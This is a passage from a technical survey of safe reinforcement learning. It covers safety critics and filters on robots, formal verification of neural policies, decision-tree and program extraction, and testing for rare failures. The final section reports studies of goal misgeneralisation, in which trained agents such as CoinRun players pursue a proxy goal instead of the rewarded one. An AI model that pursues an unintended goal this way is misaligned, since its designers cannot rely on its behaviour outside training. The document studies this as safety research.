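where $c_t$ is 1 if a violation occurs $t$ steps later and 0 otherwise. Like the expected cost of a crash, this equals the risk when there is no discounting. If the estimate for a proposed action is above a threshold, a recovery policy takes over. The recovery policy is a separate learned policy that aims to make the estimated risk as low as possible. The critic first learns from violations that people stage for it, for instance by steering the agent at the nearest obstacle.

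*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic to overestimate the risk of the actions that the current policy favours. At each step the agent draws 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if that risk is above the threshold. The method uses no staged violations or recovery policy. Failure rates during training fell by up to half compared with earlier methods.

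### Learning behind a filter

Oh and colleagues tested whether a filter can prevent every accident during training without lowering the return. A simulated car had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and drive around a circle between walls in the other. Before each step, the filter simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback policy. If the car could come to a safe stop, the filter allowed the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy took over.

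The car had no violations in five training runs of 100,000 steps on the goal task and five of 150,000 steps on the circle task. Its final return matched that of unfiltered soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, on the goal task and was higher on the circle task. Constrained policy optimisation earned less on the goal task in the same number of steps but caught up with longer training. The researchers also tried a filter that used a learned safety estimate instead of simulating the outcome. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered method.

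The result depends on favourable conditions. The filter could simulate the car's behaviour exactly, and a stationary car is safe in both tasks. The researchers also trained the fallback policy beforehand and counted violations only while training the main policy.

A guard can also protect policy search that explores by changing weights at random. In *Safe-To-Explore State Spaces*, Lundell, Krug and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a point by adding noise to 747 policy parameters. A higher-priority controller kept the arm away from an obstacle, and the policy could use only the remaining freedom of movement. The arm collided in four of ten training runs without this controller and in none of ten with it.

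Neither version learned the task within 300 attempts. When the researchers also confined the hand to a plane, which cut the number of parameters to 98, all ten runs succeeded, after 84 attempts on average. This is another counterexample to García and Fernández's claim about policy search, because the controller needed only the obstacle's position, not the policy's parameters.

### Filters on real robots

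*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) reports tests of a real robot arm controlled by a policy and a separate safety filter. The policy, a diffusion model trained on demonstrations rather than rewards, chose the arm's path. The filter controlled only the speed along that path, slowing the arm when a person was near. The arm succeeded in about 80% of its attempts with or without the filter. Without the filter, the arm was in an unsafe state 56% of the time and every attempt included a violation, while no violations occurred with it. The researchers also tried the filter with a real person, on a feeding task.

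In simulation, this filter had a 51% higher success rate than one based on a control barrier function. A likely reason is that a barrier filter can push the arm off its path into positions that the policy's training demonstrations never covered.

Abrupt interventions can also make the task fail. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a real robot arm that had to lift an open bag. A filter that switched fully on or off prevented spilling but stopped the arm from lifting the bag. A smoother filter raised the rate of safe successes from 38% to 80%.

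A more recent deployment used reinforcement learning to train the filter itself. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a humanoid robot whose walking controller follows velocity commands. A separate network, the filter, uses camera images and laser scans to adjust those commands and keep the robot away from obstacles. The filter made navigation safer in tests, and the researchers then fine-tuned it for a real Unitree G1 robot.

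### How filters fail

Like the safety checks in model-based search, a filter covers only the hazards someone has defined. The agent that controls the water tank earns its reward by saving energy, and the rules cover only the water level and the valve. If a nearly empty tank uses the least energy, the agent may leave a household short of hot water without breaking a rule.

The model behind the filter may also be wrong. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 3 metres per second squared instead of 5, a filter that brakes at 10 metres will hit the wall at 6.3 metres per second. Likewise, if 3 litres a second can flow into the water tank, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The shield's proof does not apply then, because it covers only behaviour that the model allows.

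Even a filter with an exact model may not keep a policy safe, because recognising a dangerous action does not by itself supply a safe one to replace it. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter with an exact simulator on large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The filter raised the share of safe episodes in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one combination the share rose from 40.4% to 63.4%, so more than a third of episodes were still unsafe.

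Safety critics, like the steps-to-cost model, need failures to learn from. When Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pull a block from a cluttered group, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results, but results were much worse with fewer. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that an agent without such recordings must fail a few times itself. Even when they set the permitted failure probability to zero, their agents failed repeatedly early in training, while the critic was still inaccurate. A critic can also get worse as the policy improves, because a safer policy produces fewer failures. *FAITH* (2026) therefore keeps old unsafe steps in the critic's training data.

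Some interventions come too late to prevent a violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that, in most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. They consider this encouraging, because an agent that detects danger could call a human instead. The human would still need enough time to prevent the accident, and discounting future violations can delay the alarm.

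Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and the filter uses an accurate critic, a discount factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3. At 9 metres from the wall, the car can no longer stop. But if it coasts for one more step and then brakes, the crash is still about 13 steps away, so the estimated risk is only $0.9^{13} \approx 0.25$. This is below the threshold, so the filter lets the car coast to 8 metres before it brakes, and the car hits the wall at 4.5 metres per second. Even a timely alarm would not help if the fallback could not recover, as in the 2009 helicopter competition.

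### Policies that rely on the filter

A filter also changes what the policy learns. If the policy proposes a collision and the filter turns it into a near miss, the agent receives an ordinary reward, which does not discourage it from proposing collisions. Alshiekh and colleagues note that such proposals may then be part of the best policy the agent can learn. Penalizing them helps but does not guarantee that the final policy is free of them, so the filter must stay on after training with or without the penalty.

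Recovery RL deliberately attributes the outcome to the action the agent proposed, even when the filter replaces it. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task, because it did not learn what its proposals led to. The relabelling works as long as the filter stays on.

Gadipudi and colleagues used a barrier filter while training simulated robots to cross a shared space, then tested the policies without it. One of their methods for reducing collisions without the filter is to learn only from the safe actions that the robots actually carried out. Another is to train the policy to imitate the filter in artificial near-collision states, which rarely occur in the training data because the filter prevents them. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision, first for three robots among four obstacles, as in training, and then for 16 robots among two obstacles.

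| Training behind the filter | 3 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning from executed actions | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC and imitation of the filter | 0% | 13.0% |
| Learning from executed actions and imitation | 0% | 7.0% |
| Imitation only | 0% | 2.0% |

Imitation made the biggest difference. Learning by imitation alone was safest for the larger team, but only 92.6% of its robots reached their goals, compared with 99.6% when they also learned from executed actions.

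*CBF-RL* (2025) adds a reward for respecting the barrier condition during training. A real humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. In Gadipudi and colleagues' tests on robots controlled by acceleration, the method led to collisions in at most 4% of episodes with one robot, but in 23% to 67% with three.

A designer can also train the policy for safety and keep the filter. *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026) compared these options on a walking robot, where a policy with no protection had a violation score of 1. Adding a filter without retraining reduced the score to 0.23, and adding a safety reward during training reduced it to 0.13. With both, the researchers measured no violations. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter in training and deployment,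 so that the policy learns to avoid actions that the filter would override.

### What the guarantee covers

With a policy $\pi$ and a filter $\phi$, the agent's behaviour follows the combined rule

$$a = \phi(s, \pi(s))$$

Oh and colleagues proved that a policy combined with a perfect filter never enters an error state, regardless of how the policy is trained or how bad its proposals are. They also proved that the best policy learned with such a filter, and run with the same filter, achieves as much reward as the best safe policy. The proof assumes that every episode starts in the safe set and that the system's behaviour does not change over time. The guarantee no longer holds if an operator switches off the filter.

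Gadipudi and colleagues derived a bound for policies that control a robot's speed directly and run without a filter. If the robot's speed towards an obstacle never exceeds the barrier condition's limit by more than $\bar\nu$, the robot can cross its safety margin by at most $\bar\nu/\alpha$, however long it runs. With an excess of 0.05 metres per second and $\alpha = 1$ per second, that is 5 centimetres. Training limits this excess only on average, and only in states like those it sampled, so the result bounds the probability of a collision rather than proving safety in every state.

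For robots with momentum, the error in the theory can use up most of the safety margin, so the researchers relied on tests instead. Policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 900 simulated episodes with such robots. The researchers also flew policies trained this way, without a filter, on teams of three and five real quadrotors. In 17 of 18 flights, every quadrotor reached its goal without contact.

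## Proving a policy safe or replacing it with a readable one

A team of quadrotors that avoids contact in 17 flights may still collide from an untested starting position. Verification addresses this by proving mathematically that the policy has a given property for every state in a specified range. The proof treats the network as a long formula, so nobody has to know what its weights mean. Another approach is to replace the network with a readable policy, such as a decision tree or a short program.

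### Passing a range through a network

Consider a policy that holds a drone over a mark on a line. Its input $x$ is the drone's distance to the right of the mark in metres, and its output $u$ is a push, with negative numbers meaning left. The network has two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x+1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x-1), \qquad u = 1 - h_1 + h_2$$

Both are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Within a metre of the mark, the policy pushes back in proportion to the distance, so $u = -x$. Farther out, the push stays at its maximum strength of 1.

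Suppose the designer wants to prove that a drone 0 to 2 metres to the right of the mark never pushes itself farther right, meaning that $u \le 0$. Interval bounds cover every position at once by passing the whole range through the network, whereas testing individual positions would leave gaps. Here $x+1$ lies between 1 and 3, and so does $h_1$. Since $x-1$ lies between −1 and 1, $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1. The upper bound on $u$ combines the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$, which gives $1 - 1 + 1 = 1$. The lower bound is $1 - 3 + 0 = -2$.

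The true output lies between −1 and 0, so the bounds of −2 and 1 are correct but too loose to prove the property. The unit $h_1$ is smallest when the drone is at 0 metres, and $h_2$ is largest when it is at 2 metres. The drone cannot be in both places, but interval bounds ignore that both units depend on the same input. In a deeper network, the same error occurs in every layer, and each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

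One remedy is to split the range. Between 0 and 1 metre, $h_1$ lies between 1 and 2 and $h_2$ is 0, so $u$ is at most 0. Between 1 and 2 metres, $h_1$ is at least 2 and $h_2$ is at most 1, so $u$ is again at most 0, which completes the proof. But splitting takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables. Cutting each of a helicopter's twelve variables into ten pieces makes a trillion boxes to check.

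Another remedy is to bound each unit by a linear function of the input instead of by two fixed numbers. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading verifier does this. If the number $z$ entering a ReLU can lie anywhere between a negative $l$ and a positive $r$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{r\,(z - l)}{r - l}$$

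for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For $h_2$, with $l=-1$ and $r=1$, the upper bound is $x/2$. Since $h_1$ equals $x+1$ throughout the range, the output is at most $1-(x+1)+x/2 = -x/2$, which is never positive. This proves the property without any splitting.

The verifier usually starts by searching for a counterexample with gradient descent. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds. If those are inconclusive, it splits the range into smaller pieces and bounds each one. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once. If time runs out before the verifier finishes, the designer still doesn't know whether the policy is safe.

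### The worst case

Once each ReLU is fixed as either passing its input on or outputting zero, the network is a linear function and easy to check. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ such combinations, about $10^{90}$. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether any input in a range leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every network would therefore also give fast solutions to a large class of hard problems.

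Their proof builds logic puzzles out of ReLUs. Each clause of such a puzzle requires at least one of three statements to be true. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, then

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

is 1 when the clause holds and 0 otherwise. A network can add up these results for $n$ clauses, and its output can reach $n$ only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone can confirm a proposed solution by running the network once, but showing that no solution exists may require a huge search.

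The result concerns the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their algorithm on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. The algorithm proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in a specified set of situations with an intruder directly ahead. Proving another property for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing, and the algorithm ran out of time on four more. The algorithm also found an input on which one network contradicted the table it was meant to replace.

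These proofs cover one piece of advice at a time. Katz and colleagues left showing that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision to future work.

### From one decision to a whole flight

Proving that a flight is safe requires a model of the drone as well as the policy. Suppose the drone's position $x_t$ changes by half the strength of each push $u_t$, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.5\,u_t$. The reachable set at step $t$ contains every state the drone could be in at that step, given its possible starting states. If none of the reachable sets up to step $t$ overlaps the error states, the policy is safe for those $t$ steps.

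For a drone that starts within a metre of the mark, $u=-x$, so its distance halves at every step and is less than a millimetre after ten. Interval bounds allow for a drone 1 metre from the mark moving another 0.5 metres away, although the policy never does this. The bound on the distance therefore grows to 1.5 metres after one step and 57.7 metres after ten.

Linear bounds keep the link between position and push, so they avoid the error in this example. Larger networks and curved dynamics still leave some excess at every step, which carries over to the next. Computing exact reachable sets is intractable for such systems, as *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes. Instead of bounding each step separately, one can treat all the steps as one very deep network and bound that. This avoids drawing a new box around the states after each step, but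 the bounds must pass through far more layers. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) instead combines the forward calculation with a backward one.

A designer can also train the policy to be easier to verify. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) describes training in stages, where stage $k$ aims for a proof that covers the first $k$ steps. States for which the proof fails go back into the training data. If one policy cannot cover every starting state, the method trains several, each for some of the starting states.

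The largest recent system is in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), which reports certified reachable sets for six linked quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total, over 100 steps. The certified range of positions was on average 1.37 times as wide as the range in 100,000 sampled flights. That is tight, but the quadrotors started within 0.05 of their planned positions and velocities, and the 100 steps represent only two seconds, whereas one episode of the helicopter task has 6,000 steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026) studies systems of a more typical size, including one with six variables that runs for 30 steps under a controller with three layers of 64 units.

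### Certificates for all future time

A certificate is a function that turns a claim about an entire future into a check of a single step. A Lyapunov function $V$ measures how far the machine is from its target. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and the policy must reduce it at every step by at least a fraction $\kappa$:

$$V(x_{t+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_t)$$

For the drone, $V = x^2$ works. From anywhere within 2 metres of the mark, one step reduces $V$ by at least 43%, so the drone is still within 2 metres and the same bound applies to every later step. The drone therefore approaches the mark and never leaves the region.

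A barrier certificate proves only that the machine stays in a safe region. It uses the same kind of inequality as the filters that correct actions during operation, but the verifier checks in advance that the policy's own actions satisfy that inequality in every state of the region.

For a policy with many weights, designers usually cannot write down a suitable certificate function, so they train a second network to represent it. They adjust the policy and the certificate together until the inequality holds at a large sample of states. A verifier then searches for a state where the inequality fails. The designers add any such state to the training data and repeat the process until the verifier completes the proof, which does not require anyone to understand either network.

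Most verifiers accept only a box of states, and requiring the inequality throughout a box is usually too strict, because even a good policy may not be able to recover from states near a corner. Li and colleagues therefore limit the claim to states where $V$ is below a threshold $\rho$. For each state in the box, the verifier must show either that $V$ is at least $\rho$, or that $V$ falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in the box.

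Certificates are harder to prove than reachable sets are to compute over a short time. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports proofs for systems with two state variables that were 40 to 10,000 times faster than an older verifier's. Full proofs were already difficult with six variables, and the stability of three such systems was tested but not proved. The researchers could still prove that one of the three, a simplified quadrotor, never leaves a certain region. For a twelve-variable quadrotor, the method produced a working controller but no proof.

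Newer methods are extending what can be verified. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes a verifier that uses limits on how sharply a network can curve to discard large parts of the search. *Hyperlyve* (2026) divides the state space into the regions where a ReLU network is linear and checks the certificate in each one. It lists these regions over 150 times faster than competing tools and proved the stability of systems that other leading verifiers could not handle. But the paper also shows that checking this kind of certificate is co-NP-complete, so very hard cases will probably remain.

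Some proofs establish only a probability of safety. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) certifies that a neural network policy has at least a 95% probability of swinging up a randomly disturbed pendulum without entering forbidden states. This bound comes from a model instead of test runs, but the pendulum has only two state variables.

The networks in certificate problems are also small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists a benchmark on Lyapunov stability with 275 parameters and another on certificates for control systems with 1,000 to 4,000. The largest image classifier in the competition has 138 million parameters, but a proof about an image classifier typically covers slight changes to a single picture and involves no sequence of decisions.

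### What a proof takes for granted

A proof about a policy's behaviour applies to the real machine only if the model of the machine is right. The model of the drone has no wind. If a steady wind carried the drone 0.6 metres to the right at every step, the policy could not hold it, because its strongest push moves the drone only 0.5 metres. The certificate would still be mathematically correct, but only for a drone in still air. Li and colleagues show how to include every disturbance up to a stated size in the proof, though the designer has to know how strong the wind can get. With winds of up to 0.2 metres per step, for example, one can prove that the drone settles within about 0.4 metres of the mark.

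Like a safety filter, a proof covers only the dangers that someone has defined. Such a definition is easy to write for a speed limit but not for a camera image. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a policy that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The inputs to the verification problem are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Another network turns these four numbers into an image. A proof covers only the images that this network can generate, so it may not cover a runway with a fallen branch on it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists among the current challenges the limited range of properties that designers can express and the difficulty of modelling the environment correctly.

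Computers round numbers, while most proofs assume exact arithmetic. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, such a counterexample no longer overturns a proof. Verifiers can also contain errors, and the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one. The AI coding agent Claude Code did most of the work on vibecheck, the tool that placed second in 2026, over two months.

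A safety proof covers only one fixed set of weights. An agent that is still learning changes its weights after every batch of episodes, so the designer must either repeat the proof each time or let the agent explore with unverified policies. Verification is therefore mainly useful for the final policy, unless it is fast enough to run inside the training loop.

### Extracting a decision tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, train a decision tree to imitate a network that is difficult to verify. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state, such as whether the pole leans more than two degrees to the left, and the results determine the action. This structure makes the tree much easier to verify than the network, and a small tree is also easy to read.

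VIPER trains a decision tree to copy the trained network. In the first round, the network controls the machine, and VIPER records the network's action in each state and fits a tree to these examples. In every later round, the latest tree takes control, and VIPER records what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches. It adds these examples to the earlier ones and fits a new tree. As with PI-SRL's list of cases, the copy's mistakes show where it needs more examples. After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best.

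VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake is expensive. It samples each state in proportion to

$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

which is the difference between the teacher's expected return and the return after the worst possible action. Suppose the teacher expects a return of 200 in two states of a balancing task. With the pole upright, the worst push still leads to 195, so the weight is 5. With the pole about to fall, the worst push leads to 20, so the weight is 180 and the state is 36 times as likely to enter the sample.

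How often a policy agrees with the teacher can be a poor measure of its quality. Bastani and colleagues constructed a problem in which one policy copies the teacher in every state but one and earns no reward, because the only turn toward the goal is in that state. Another policy disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward. Weighting by $w(s)$ ranks the two correctly and also produces smaller trees. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and actions combined) for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for a version without the weights.

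| Task | Nodes | Score, network → tree | Proof about the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 → 21 | Small changes to the state do not alter the action, at five sampled states |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 → 250 | Never loses, after a repair |
| Cart and pole | 3 | 200 → 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps |
| Running half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,189 → 4,014 | None |

The scores on the first three tasks are the highest possible. The Pong policies use the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, because a tree cannot easily work from the pixels.

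In simplified Pong, winning every test game did not prove that the tree would always win. The verifier found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and missed the ball. Because the tree was readable, the researchers could find the faulty action and replace it with a safer one by adding a question at the top of the tree. The verifier then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses, assuming the ball has a minimum vertical speed. The proof covers any number of steps because it shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always comes back up.

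The proofs for the cart and pole are weaker. The proof in the table replaces the true physics with a linear approximation. When Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that the pole settles upright, they found that neither the tree nor the original network had this property, despite their perfect scores. They had to train a new tree with a different teacher, a conventional controller based on a model of the cart. They could then prove stability only in a small region, and that proof also used an approximation of the physics.

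A tree with 9,757 nodes is too large for a person to read usefully, a criticism that *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes of VIPER. A person can always look up which questions led to an action, but cannot work through a deep tree by hand. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance, so some of their complexity may be unnecessary.

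### Policies written as programs

A short program can express rules, such as adding up recent errors, that would take a decision tree many nodes. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) searched for programs that drive a simulated racing car. The search started from a template in which the program chooses between simple controllers. Each controller combines the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in the error. The search had to find the program's numerical parameters and the conditions for switching between controllers.

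A small change to a program can alter its behaviour completely, so searching by reward alone works badly. Verma and colleagues first trained a neural network to drive, then searched for a program that imitates it. Like VIPER, the method lets the current program drive and records what the network would have done in the same situations. Without the network, the search found a program that took more than twice as long per lap on the easier track. On the harder track, twelve hours of searching found no program that could finish.

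One resulting program controls the acceleration using only two of the 29 sensors. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. The table shows that making the policy readable worsened its performance.

| Track | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Easier training track, lap time | 54 s | 62 s |
| Harder training track, lap time | 110 s | 159 s |
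| Four new tracks | Crashed on all four | Finished all four |

The program was 13% slower on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one, but it was more reliable on tracks it had never seen. It also steered more smoothly and handled missing sensor readings better. Some of these advantages may come from driving more slowly, and the comparison does not separate the effect of speed from that of readability.

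The proofs about these programs give little assurance against crashes. Verma and colleagues proved that the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 between two steps if the engine speed has been nearly constant. They also proved limits on the program's actions, but these were far wider than the range the simulator allows. Proving that the car stays on the track would have required a model of the car and the track. A readable program makes it easier to reason about the policy in such a proof, but not about the physics.

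The loss of performance is sometimes small. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) reports simple programs that swing up a pendulum almost as well as the policies they imitate. The evidence is better for small tasks with a few meaningful state variables than for controlling walking robots or working from camera images.

### The copy and the original

A proof about a tree protects a machine only if the tree controls it. If the network stays in control, the tree approximates the network and is reliable only in states where the two agree. The losing position in simplified Pong affected the tree but not the network it came from, and Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether the network had other losing positions. A tree could also behave well in a state where the network fails. The tree's training examples come mostly from states the tree itself visits,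 so training is unlikely to reveal either kind of error in rare situations.

Replacing the network avoids this problem but may reduce performance. It also weakens García and Fernández's argument that nobody can extract an agent's knowledge from network weights, since VIPER recovers a usable rule by querying the network for its actions, without reading the weights. But a tree returns an action for every state, familiar or not, so the designer would still need a separate record of the states the agent has visited.

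## What tests and internal inspection reveal, and what they miss

Formal proofs cover only small systems, and readable replacements often perform worse, so most designers judge a network policy by running it. But tests often miss rare failures, and they cover only the conditions the tester thought to include.

### How much a clean record proves

If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the usual upper limit on the failure rate after a clean record:

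$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Koppejan and Whiteson's repaired helicopter agent flew 300 runs without a failure, but its failure rate could still be as high as about 1% per run. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. The runs also have to resemble the conditions of use, and repeated runs in the same wind add less evidence than as many runs in different winds.

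Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a carmaker for whom one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if it causes less than one accident per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident of that, the company would need about 300 million test miles without an accident, and it would have to repeat the test after any change to the policy's weights.

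Tests in simulation can also miss rare failures. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, which took just under 300,000 episodes. A typical finished policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 10,000 episodes would have a 91% chance of showing no falls, and a test as long as the training would still show none about 7% of the time.

### Looking for failures on purpose

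A tester can find failures much faster by choosing difficult starting conditions, such as an awkward posture for the humanoid or a sharply winding track for a car. But when a policy almost never fails, nobody knows which conditions are difficult for it. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the probability of failure, using records from earlier versions of the same policy, which failed far more often. The network's inputs were the starting condition and details of the version, such as how long it had trained.

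To search for a failure, the tester draws many random starting conditions, picks the one with the highest predicted risk, and runs the finished policy from there. If the policy succeeds, the tester draws a new set. Predicting the risk of a starting condition takes very little computation compared with simulating an episode.

The predictor can also help estimate the overall failure rate, if the tester weights the episodes to restore the original odds, as Greenberg and colleagues did in training. Suppose 1% of starting positions are hard, and the policy fails in one out of a hundred episodes from those and never from the others. Its true failure rate is one in 10,000, so 1,000 random episodes would probably show no failures. If the tester instead starts half of the 1,000 episodes from hard positions, about five fail. Hard positions are 50 times as common in this test as in random episodes,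 so each failure counts as one fiftieth. The estimate is 0.1 failures per 1,000 episodes, which matches the true rate.

For each approach, the table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, over five policies per task, followed by the number needed to estimate the failure rate reliably. An estimate counts as reliable if it has a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the true rate.

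| Purpose and method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

In the median case, the predictor found failures with 198 times fewer episodes in driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. This cut the humanoid's expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, which reruns the starting conditions that caused failures during training, needed about 10,000 episodes for the humanoid. It found no failures in one of the five humanoid policies, which had apparently learned to handle those starting conditions but could still fail from others.

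Better estimates also help a designer choose between policies. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy by random testing, 36 never failed, so the test could not rank those 36. Using the predictor, they selected a policy more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing.

The method assumes that earlier versions fail in ways related to the final one. If the last stage of training introduces a new kind of fall, the predictor has no examples of it and may direct testing away from it. The researchers reduced this risk for the humanoid by using a predictor that estimates a higher chance of failure for starting conditions unlike those in its data. This is the kind of familiarity check inside a neural network that García and Fernández considered out of reach, although it is part of the tester, not the policy. The researchers also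 suggest running random tests in parallel, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

Even a perfect search of the training conditions can't find a failure that occurs only outside them. One such failure is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what its designer rewarded.

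Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the level layout varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to complete these levels reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

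The reward was correct, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. More tests on levels like those in training would not have revealed it either, because "go right" and "get the coin" produce the same behaviour there. The limit of $3/n$ on the failure rate would have applied only to such levels.

A success rate on the new levels can also mislead, because an agent that runs to the right often touches the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from avoiding hazards better, so the 59% score is almost no evidence that the agent was trying to get the coin.

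Other tasks produced similar errors. A simulated mouse that always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the cheese moved. Another agent, trained in mazes with few keys, earned rewards for opening chests but learned to collect keys. In mazes with plenty of keys, it went out of its way to gather all of them before opening the last chests, although it needed only half.

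More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement in CoinRun when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But the designer has to know which feature to vary. The levels in the original experiment already had diverse layouts, so the agent learned to jump over obstacles, but it didn't learn to seek the coin.

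The agent's critic had learned a different wrong goal from the policy's. Its estimate of future reward was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Inferring the policy's goal from the critic would therefore have given the wrong answer.

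### Predicting goals from training history

If researchers know how an agent was trained, they can sometimes predict what it will pursue elsewhere. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes. Most agents trained on one object and then on another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

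They tested whether the choices were consistent by giving each object a score, so that the probability of choosing object A over object B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

If an agent prefers A to B and B to C by one point each, it should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, because each of these agents had seen only one object at a time.

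Agents often kept preferences from the first stage of training through the second, even for features that no longer earned reward. The order of the stages could also change their final preferences. An agent's performance on its latest task is therefore not enough to predict how it will behave elsewhere. Brown and Young built a simple model of how a few preferences change during training, and it predicted the choices of agents with types of training history it had not been fitted to.

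Such predictions may not carry over between settings. In these mazes, shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found that colour mattered more in their maze experiment, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both studies used simple games, and neither establishes a rule for robots or other complex systems.

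A readable policy can make this kind of error easier to find. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision tree trained in a grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree consistently solved the task, as did other methods, but its rules showed that it had learned the wrong goal. With a network, the designer would have needed external tools or specially designed tests to find the error.

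### Go programs with a hidden weakness

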